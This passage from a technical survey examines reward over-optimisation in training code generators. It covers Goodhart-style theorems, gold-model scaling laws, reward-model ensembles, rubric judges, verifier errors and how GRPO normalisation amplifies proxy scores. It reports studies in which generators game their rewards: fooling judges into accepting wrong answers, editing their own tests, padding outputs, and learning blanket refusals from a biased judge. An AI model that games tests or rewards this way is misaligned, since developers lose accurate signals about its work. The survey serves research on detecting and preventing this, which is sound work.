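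If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises expected quality without limit. In tests on two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Reward models of this general kind have still shown over-optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails in practice.

The effect of over-optimising a proxy depends on how its error relates to quality, as well as on the shape of the error's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when the error is independent of quality, the tail determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and constructed a case in which low-quality outputs tend to have larger errors. In that case, expected quality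 falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. Among the heavy-tailed errors they considered, it falls faster when the tail is lighter.

Keeping each proxy between 0 and 1, as in the earlier formulas, prevents the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe, but not the milder rise and fall in the example with the erratic judge. The test gate does not prevent that catastrophe, because a program with a false 10,000-fold speed-up may pass every test. Capping the recorded speed-up would help, but with a cap of 20, a program that really ran 50 times as fast would earn no more than one that ran 20 times as fast.

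### Attributes that the proxy omits

Quality can also fall when the proxy measures its chosen attributes without error but leaves others out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that every attribute adds to quality and uses up some of a limited resource, while the proxy depends on only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could still raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resource to increase a scored one.

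In their illustration, total utility is the sum of four attributes' values, and the squares of those values can sum to at most 100. They had a recommendation system in mind, but the attributes could also be a program's correctness, speed, readability and security, with only correctness and speed scored. A program with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7 has a quality of 16, the sum of all four, and a proxy score of 2, the sum of the first two. Shifting effort towards the scored attributes first improves the program. When all four values are 5, its quality is 20 and its proxy score is 10. If the shift continues until readability and security reach a minimum of 0, the proxy score rises to 14.1, but quality falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

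A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Declining returns from each attribute can be enough to meet the first condition. The loss is not literally unlimited for code, since a program can only become so unreadable. The assumption of scarcity is also doubtful for some attributes, such as clear variable names, which use almost no resources. But checking inputs for malicious content takes time, so a bonus for speed directly rewards removing the checks.

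A hard gate stops the generator from trading tested behaviour for a higher proxy score. For example, a program that runs faster because it drops its input checks gets no credit for speed if the tests include malicious inputs, but it passes and gets that credit if they include only ordinary ones. Among passing artifacts, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies again, with the proxies as the scored attributes. Anything that neither the tests nor the proxies measure can fall to the lowest level at which the tests still pass.

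They propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or continually revising the proxy. A developer might approximate the first remedy by rewarding small edits, which leave most of a program unchanged. The second works in their model if each revised proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, the optimiser wastes no resources, and the state changes slowly compared with how often the proxy is revised. The Qwen Team similarly argues in *The Verification Horizon* that checks on generated code have to develop along with the generator.

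Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a standard economic model in which a worker divides limited effort among several tasks. For each quality attribute, they compare the weight that drives the generator's behaviour with the weight in the developer's true objective. The ratio is

λ·(r/w) + (1 − λ) for a measured attribute

1 − λ for an unmeasured attribute

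Here r is the attribute's weight in the reward, w is its true weight, and λ is how far the generator's behaviour follows the reward instead of the true objective. Suppose that correctness, style and security matter equally, the reward covers the first two at their true weights and omits security, and λ is 0.5. The generator then acts as if correctness and style had their full weight and security had half, so the ratios are 1, 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the generator spends about 44% of its effort on correctness, 44% on style and 11% on security, instead of a third on each.

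Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug. However, their proof compares how the generator allocates effort with an ideal allocation, not with how it behaved before training. A generator that devotes 11% of its effort to security might have devoted 5% before training. The model therefore supports the claim that unmeasured attributes get too little effort, but not the stronger claim that they get worse.

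### Why quality can rise before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent each policy, or way of behaving, as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. These points fill a shape with flat faces, and any reward corresponds to a direction across it. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise while training moves through the interior. Once training reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

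In a two-dimensional version, suppose that a program has room for three additions, each of which is either an edge-case check or a comment. Each check adds 2 to quality and each comment adds 1, but the judge's mark goes up by 1 for a check and 2 for a comment. The steepest way to raise the mark is to add two comments for every check, which fills the program with one check and two comments, for a quality of 4 and a mark of 5. The only way to raise the mark further is to replace the check with a third comment, which raises the mark to 6 but lowers quality to 3.

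Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule that stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is the proxy's steepest possible gain multiplied by sin θ, where θ is an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. In the example the angle is 37 degrees, so the cutoff is 1.34. The mark first rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, then by only 0.71 once the program is full, so the rule stops training there, when quality is 4.

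In tests of the theory on grid worlds and other small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the permitted angle. The guarantee also depends on the developer's estimate of that angle, and it no longer holds if the true angle is larger.

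The same geometry applies to a gated reward, because a gate only changes the reward each artifact receives. In the example, the gate discourages replacing the check with a comment only if a test covers the edge case, since the replacement then makes the program fail. Without such a test, the program passes before and after the replacement, and the gate makes no difference.

### When two rewards can disagree

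*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers only how rewards rank policies and makes no assumptions about noise or limited resources. For a language model, a policy is a generator with particular probabilities for its outputs. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its main theorem covers any set of policies whose probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range. On such a set, two rewards that each distinguish at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This still holds when the set is restricted to policies close to the best possible proxy score.

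A proxy that never reverses the true order of two programs can still reverse the order of two generators, because a generator's average score depends on the probability of each program it writes. Suppose that being correct, secure and readable is worth one point each, and that the proxy counts only correctness and security. If one program leads another on the proxy, it leads by at least one point, and the other can make up at most one point on readability, so the true order is never reversed. Now compare two generators. One always writes secure, readable but incorrect programs, and averages 2 true points and 1 proxy point. The other always writes secure but unreadable programs, half of them correct, and averages 1.5 on both. The second generator scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

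Best-of-n selection chooses from a finite list, which is a more favourable case. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, some informative, unhackable proxy exists that is not just a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition: the policies must not all lie on a single line, as they would if they differed only in how they mixed the same two behaviours. Finding a suitable proxy still requires knowledge of the true ranking.

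If every passing artifact is better than every failing one, a pass/fail result leaves many pairs of finished artifacts tied but ranks none in the wrong order. Proxy scores behind a hard gate break the ties among passing artifacts, but they can rank a worse artifact above a better one. In training, even the test result alone is hackable, because one generator can pass more often than another while its passing programs are worse in ways the tests do not measure.

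The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will move from the better member to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *The Verification Horizon* makes a stronger claim than the theorem supports when it cites this line of research and calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation. Recent evidence suggests that the way a proxy disagrees with the true reward matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models using seven verifiers with different defects, in a setting where the exact true reward of every output was known. Defects that preserved the ranking of outputs did no harm, even when the verifier was a language-model judge. Overly generous verifiers led to reward hacking, in one case through padding with extra citations.

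### What remains exposed behind the gate

Suppose that the earlier selection example includes a test gate, that half of the 100 candidates pass, that passing is unrelated to readability, and that the judge's mark measures readability with the same noise as before. Without the gate, the winner has an expected readability of 1.77 but fails the tests half the time. With a hard gate, the developer chooses among about 50 candidates, and the winner always passes but has an expected readability of 1.59. If only ten candidates passed, its expected readability would be 1.09. The gate therefore lowers expected readability relatively little when many candidates pass, though the judge's errors still account for half of the winner's mark.

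Suppose instead that the tests and the proxy track the same quality, and that the tests pass exactly the better half of all artifacts. Quality then varies much less among passing artifacts than among all artifacts (a variance of 0.36 instead of 1), while the judge's errors stay the same size. The correlation between the judge's mark and quality therefore drops from 0.71 across all artifacts to 0.52 among those that pass. Behind a hard gate, the judge ranks only working programs, and a developer who validates it on a mixture of working and broken ones will overestimate how well it does this. The validation set should therefore contain only passing artifacts.

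The tests may also accept some incorrect artifacts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) where a pass/fail reward comes from tests that accept every correct artifact and some incorrect ones. The average reward equals the share of artifacts accepted, regardless of how many of those are correct. If acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while the incorrect share of accepted artifacts rises from 10% to 40%, the average reward goes up, but the share of all artifacts that are correct falls from 45% to 42%.

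Moya and colleagues derived the condition under which the share of wrong but accepted artifacts grows. These artifacts help determine the direction of each update, which contributes to growth, and this contribution increases with their share. A second contribution depends on whether changes that favour correct artifacts over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong ones over correct ones. The second contribution can raise or lower the share, so growth is possible but not certain.

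They also proved that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone, because the tests can return the same results whether all accepted artifacts are correct or some are wrong. For the same reason, no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing the number of correct artifacts.

One reason to keep proxy scores behind the gate is that they can add information about correctness that the tests don't provide. The impossibility result assumes that the developer has only the test results to go on, but a judge that can recognise a hard-coded answer supplies more. Damani and colleagues' second network did this when it learned to recognise programs that had edited their own tests. A proxy helps only if it gives incorrect artifacts that pass the tests lower scores than correct ones. If it scores them higher, it adds to the pressure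 to produce them.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust the training updates. They prove that a sufficiently strong correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct outputs more likely at that point in training. In an experiment with a language model, the test-based reward rose while correctness fell, and auditing only part of the accepted outputs reversed the trend.

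## How over-optimisation has been measured

The theorems don't establish whether or how soon quality falls in an ordinary training run. Testing this requires optimising a generator against one score while tracking a better one that isn't used directly in the optimisation. Human ratings would be the natural choice for the better score, but plotting curves for dozens of runs takes more ratings than most researchers can pay for.

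### The gold-model design

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model instead. A reward model is a network that reads an answer and returns a number for its quality. Theirs, called the "gold" model, had 6 billion parameters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and each pair was labelled with the answer that scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that uses a critic.

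The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the proxy score went on climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold curves, where R is the gain over the starting model and d is the square root of the KL distance:

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable.

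| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2β·d | α − β − β·log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL distance of 4, which takes about 150 candidates by the usual formula. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL distance of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL distance of 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. This sensitivity matters because, in the reinforcement learning runs, a larger proxy reduced β and left α almost unchanged.

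Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial rather than deriving them. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The KL distances on the best-of-n curve come from the usual formula, which gives only an upper bound, so it is safer to read the curve in terms of the number of candidates. Developers also cannot compare KL distances between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning used a far larger distance for the same improvement.

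Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

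*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the better measure, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation.

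*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combines the amount of data and the distance in one law, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model gains nothing without more data. Ignoring constants, 100,000 comparisons would support a distance of 11.5, and ten times as many would add only 2.3. The older curves already showed that more data helps, but this law implies that buying a later peak with data alone is very expensive.

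### Rewards with several components

A reward for code often adds up several proxy scores, and each may stop being useful at a different point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line in the original transcript. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The study compared these rewards with a better measure of quality, an average of other automatic metrics for wording and diversity.

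Training on either of the two rewards alone first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The reward value at which the score began to fall is called a proxy point. A surface fitted to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards had its highest point at different reward values from the two proxy points found separately.

An invented formula shows how this can happen. Let a be a program's style score, b a judge's mark, and let the developer's rating be

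4a + 4b − a² − b² − a·b

If either a or b stays at 0, the rating peaks when the other is 2. The last term represents overlap between the two scores and moves the joint peak to a = b = 1.33, where the rating is 5.3. Raising both scores to 2 gives a rating of 4, no better than raising only one of them.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points as targets. Their best method adjusts the weights during training, raising a component's weight while its score is below the target and lowering it once the score is above. It beat a weighted sum with fixed weights, even though they used ten preliminary runs to tune each method. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results, and estimating the targets jointly worked better than estimating them separately.

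The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and two rewards, so the numbers will not carry over to code. The dependence between components probably will carry over, since a style checker and a judge often reward the same features. A limit that is safe for the judge's mark alone may then be too high once the developer adds a style score. The limit may also be hard to estimate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applied the method to a single reward based on a language model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative point. An ordinary hard gate has no such limit, because a passing program earns more as the judge's mark rises, up to the maximum mark.

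### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to score each output with an ensemble of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the gold-model design, with up to 12,500 candidates for best-of-n. It tested the plain average and two more cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty from the average when the models disagree. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, even with 25% label noise in the training data, but PPO still needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

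Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It also found that one network with three output heads reached a gold score similar to that of three separate networks.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models did better than single models, and that they generalised best when their members differed in the random seed for pretraining and not only for fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. Neither averaging the scores nor taking the lowest one removes such shared errors. If three reward models all overrate functions with long comments, the lowest of their three scores is also too high.

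### Rubrics and judge models

Many recent systems score outputs with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, like the checklists for web pages. A judge model checks which criteria an output meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because a rubric spells out what counts as quality, one might expect it to make over-optimisation less likely.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that over-optimisation still occurs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, which cost 20 times as much, also graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's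 score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Removing a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each step made shortcuts less dependable and raised the stronger judge's science score late in training by up to 7 points, but that score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

The judge's accuracy makes a large difference to over-optimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three frontier models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last one and measured the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. This agrees with the older finding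 that better proxies delay or reduce over-optimisation. With the weaker judge, the increase was almost the same for generators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which also fits the 2022 result on generator size.

With the weaker judge, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward would keep an over-optimised one. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reports that an independent judge's score improved while the proxy score fell from 0.5640 to 0.5492, using a method that reduces the influence of proxy scores that look unreliable.

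Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less compute, based on the generator's probabilities. They showed the generator the rubric, let it write answers, and measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This figure closely followed the panel's score during training, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

All these experiments used another model as the better measure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) instead used school mathematics problems with known answers. The judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution. The table gives results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

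| Generator | Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2 judge, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5 billion | The known answer | no judge | 61% → 65% |

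The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. One accepted solution was right until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The control in the bottom row, which used the known answers as the reward, shows that the larger generator could improve. With that reward, it gained 5.4 points on a larger test of 500 problems. The smaller generator showed no clear gain even with the known answers, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge.

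These runs don't fit the pattern of a rise followed by a fall, because accuracy did not clearly rise. Optimisation may improve accuracy only briefly, or not at all, when the judge accepts many wrong answers from the start. Wang also found that judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less by the end, although this finding is based on twelve pairings of small models.

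### Accuracy on a fixed test set

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the accuracy of creative-writing judges on a fixed set of examples was not a reliable guide to their robustness to optimisation, so a developer who chooses a judge by that accuracy may not get a safer one. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust. The 2026 study compared smaller judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. Its gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes for stories on Reddit.

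The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, generators trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Even among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than a later version with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

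Larger judges generally trained better generators, even when the judge was already larger than the generator, which supports the 2022 result on proxy size. The 2022 result on generator size looks less certain. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter generator around step 320. But Gao and colleagues measured the peak by KL distance instead of steps, so the two findings may be compatible.

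A judge's accuracy on a fixed set is measured on outputs that the model may soon stop producing as it trains. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's faithfulness among the best outputs is what matters. When a judge scores only programs that pass a test gate, those outputs are the best of the passing programs.

### Reward models for code

With code, an experimenter can train against a learned score and then run the resulting programs, which is a better measure than another model's score. Before 2026, the results of such training were discouraging, with instability and reward hacking. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problems with two existing reward models and then built one that did better. They trained it on pairs of programs for the same problem, where one program passed all the tests and the other failed at least one.

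| Reward used to train the 8-billion-parameter generator | Correct programs, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.0% |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2% |
| Execution tests | 37.0% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% |

With a 14-billion-parameter generator, CodeScaler's lead over the tests grew to 4.2 points. On a larger set of problems, the run with SkyworkRM collapsed. Zhu and colleagues credit their result partly to a gate under which code that does not parse earns 0 and all other code earns a positive reward, ln(1 + e^z), where z is the raw score.

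Training a generator on a learned score can make it write correct programs more often than training it on the tests themselves, so the earlier pessimism about learned scores needs revising. This does not show that the score is safe to optimise indefinitely. The benchmark results come from selected points in training rather than the whole run, and the reward model was itself trained on test results.

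### When the better measure is also a model

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. Any mismatch between the gold model and what people want stays invisible. The earlier selection example gives a sense of how much this could hide. Let quality Q, a shared error S and the proxy's own error E be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1:

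gold = Q + S

proxy = Q + S + E

Of 100 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score has, in expectation, a proxy score of 4.35, a gold score of 2.90 and a true quality of 1.45. An experimenter who compared the proxy score with the gold score would measure a shortfall of 1.45, half the true shortfall of 2.90.

Raychev and colleagues' proxies came from the same family as the gold model and learned from the same labels, either of which makes shared errors plausible. A different and much larger judge compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training. It rated those from training with verdict-only judges higher in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking. In one setting, 94% of the verdict-only outputs opened with the same line at the point where the gold model's score peaked.

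A stronger judge with the same rubric also cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric-based comparison alone would have made the training look successful. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so these losses barely lowered the score. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes.

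Yang and colleagues partly defend model-based measures. They argue that a gold judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the proxy rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change as the generator changes could cause this. The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works around this problem by adding known biases to the judge, so the experimenters know in advance what the generator can exploit, though planted biases may be simpler than natural ones.

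Average scores can hide a failure on one type of question, even when the correct answers are known. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, but this did not show up in the overall accuracy and abstention rates.

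A judge can also miss damage that a parser would catch. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, re-evaluated a generator trained on a judge's reward and found that 66.9% of its programs did not parse. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge still accepted at least one program on 96.4% of problems, compared with 97.2% for the untrained model. At least one program passed execution tests on 28.3% of problems for the trained generator and 44.2% for the untrained model. A generator trained on execution tests showed similar damage, and the cause is unknown, so these results are evidence about how well the judge detects broken code, not about over-optimisation.

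Execution also has weaknesses as a gold measure. Some of Fetanat's prompts did not state the function name that the tests expected. When he supplied the names in a separate run, the untrained model's score on the affected benchmark rose from 12% to 79%. Execution also does not measure readability or maintainability. Measuring how over-optimisation affects these qualities would require repeated ratings from maintainers during training, which none of these experiments collected.

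## What the generator learns when every sample passes or every sample fails

A reward formula can rank every passing artifact above every failing one and still have little influence on a training run. GRPO computes advantages from reward differences within a group, the samples drawn for a single prompt, so that ranking matters only in groups that contain both passes and failures. When every sample in a group passes or every sample fails, the update depends only on differences in their proxy scores. If those scores are also equal, the group's rewards produce no update.

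### How often a whole group agrees

Suppose the generator passes the tests for a prompt with probability p and draws G independent samples. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all pass with probability p^G. For groups of eight, the shares are roughly:

| Chance that one sample passes | All fail | Mixed | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
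| 50% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| 95% | 0% | 34% | 66% |

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained models to repair short buggy programs, using a group of six samples per program. In one run, every sample passed in 51% of the groups and every sample failed in 14%, so the other 35% had both passes and failures.

Which scores drive the update depends on the formula:

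| Reward | All fail | Mixed | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | nothing | tests | nothing |
| Weighted sum | proxies | tests and proxies | proxies |
| Hard gate | nothing | tests and proxies | proxies |
| Soft gate | share of tests passed, times proxies | tests and proxies | proxies |
| Banded score | proxies | tests and proxies | proxies |

With a hard gate, every sample in an all-fail group gets a reward of zero. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, and the samples use computing time without teaching the generator anything. A KL penalty can still change the model's weights, but only by pulling the model back towards its starting point. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants at many checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. This doesn't establish that the missing updates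 caused the poor performance, since a weaker model also has more problems on which every sample fails.

### Why a small weight does not keep the proxy small

In an all-pass group, each sample earns the same credit for passing plus a weight w times its judge score s. The credit for passing cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the weight cancels when it divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (w·s_i − w·mean of s) / (w·standard deviation of s) = (s_i − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

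Take four sorting functions that all pass, with 1 point for passing.

| Judge's score | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 0.01 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.006 | −1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.007 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.007 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.008 | +1.41 |

Cutting the weight a hundredfold as a precaution changes nothing in this group. In practice the weight cancels only approximately, because implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for a reward based on agreement with the group's majority answer, and shows that it holds as long as the weighted spread is much larger than that constant.

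The weight does matter in mixed groups. Suppose two functions fail and two pass with judge scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and the weight is 0.1. With a pass-only bonus, the rewards are 0, 0, 1.06 and 1.08, and the two passing functions get advantages of 0.98 and 1.02, a gap of about 0.04. In the all-pass group, the same difference in judge scores produced a gap of 2.83, about 75 times as large. As the generator improves and more groups pass outright, the proxy therefore gains influence even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

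Zhan and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Besides the test result, their reward included a score for precise editing, which combines the share of bugs fixed with the share of edited lines that a fix needed. They trained with GRPO using different weights for this score. Raising the weight from zero to 1/6 increased edit precision from 33.4% to 63.6%. Raising it further, up to 5/6, changed the pass rate, precision and combined score by at most 2.5 points each, no more than the difference between repeated runs at one weight.

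Proxy-only updates can be harmless. With a version of GRPO that standardises the two scores separately, Zhan and colleagues' smallest model passed the tests about as often as one trained on tests alone (55.3% and 55.1%), but edited 3.0 lines per task instead of 13.8. Their editing score is unusually trustworthy, though, because it is based on running the code to check whether each edit repaired anything. Standardising a judge's readability scores would produce equally large advantages from much weaker evidence.

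The advantages can grow larger if an implementation pools more samples. In a pool of n, the largest possible advantage is √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four samples and about 14 for 200. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents whose training collapsed after they received a small extra reward at every step. The implementation standardised up to 200 steps together. The extra reward produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, so limiting the size of a proxy reward does not limit its effect.

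Some correct programs also lose probability. Advantages average zero within a group, so if four passing functions have different scores, at least one must get a negative advantage. A passing function can also get one in a mixed group, as *GDEPO* (2026) proves for rewards that add auxiliary terms to correctness. A hard gate does not prevent this. With the earlier weights of 0.3 for passing and 0.7 for proxies, suppose three functions pass with proxy scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and a fourth fails and earns 0. The first earns 0.37, which is below the group mean of 0.56, so its advantage is −0.47.

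### Small differences and noisy judges

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how far apart the scores were. Judge scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 would have given the same four advantages as the scores in the table. If a judge's scores typically vary by 0.01 when it scores the same function again, the whole update could be noise.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on this noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. If the noise in the judge's scores stays the same, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples the bound.

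*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the remedy of subtracting the mean without the division. This improved the quality and variety of answers with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. Rewards behind a test gate mix the two cases, because they distinguish passes from failures with almost no noise but are noisy among the passes.

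### Variants of GRPO that keep the weight

Without the division, the four functions in the table get advantages of −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1 if the weight is 1, and a hundredth of those values if the weight is 0.01. The weight then controls the size of the advantages, as the designer intended. Dr. GRPO (a variant of the method) and the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 both omit the division.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not always work well with several rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. With standard GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs, but without the division the figure was 0%. The rewards' scales may explain part of this. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1,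 so the format reward had little influence without rescaling.

Their own method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), standardises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards. For a test reward and one proxy, the steps are:

1. Standardise the test results within the group, and standardise the proxy scores within the group.
2. Multiply each by its weight and add them.
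3. Standardise the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

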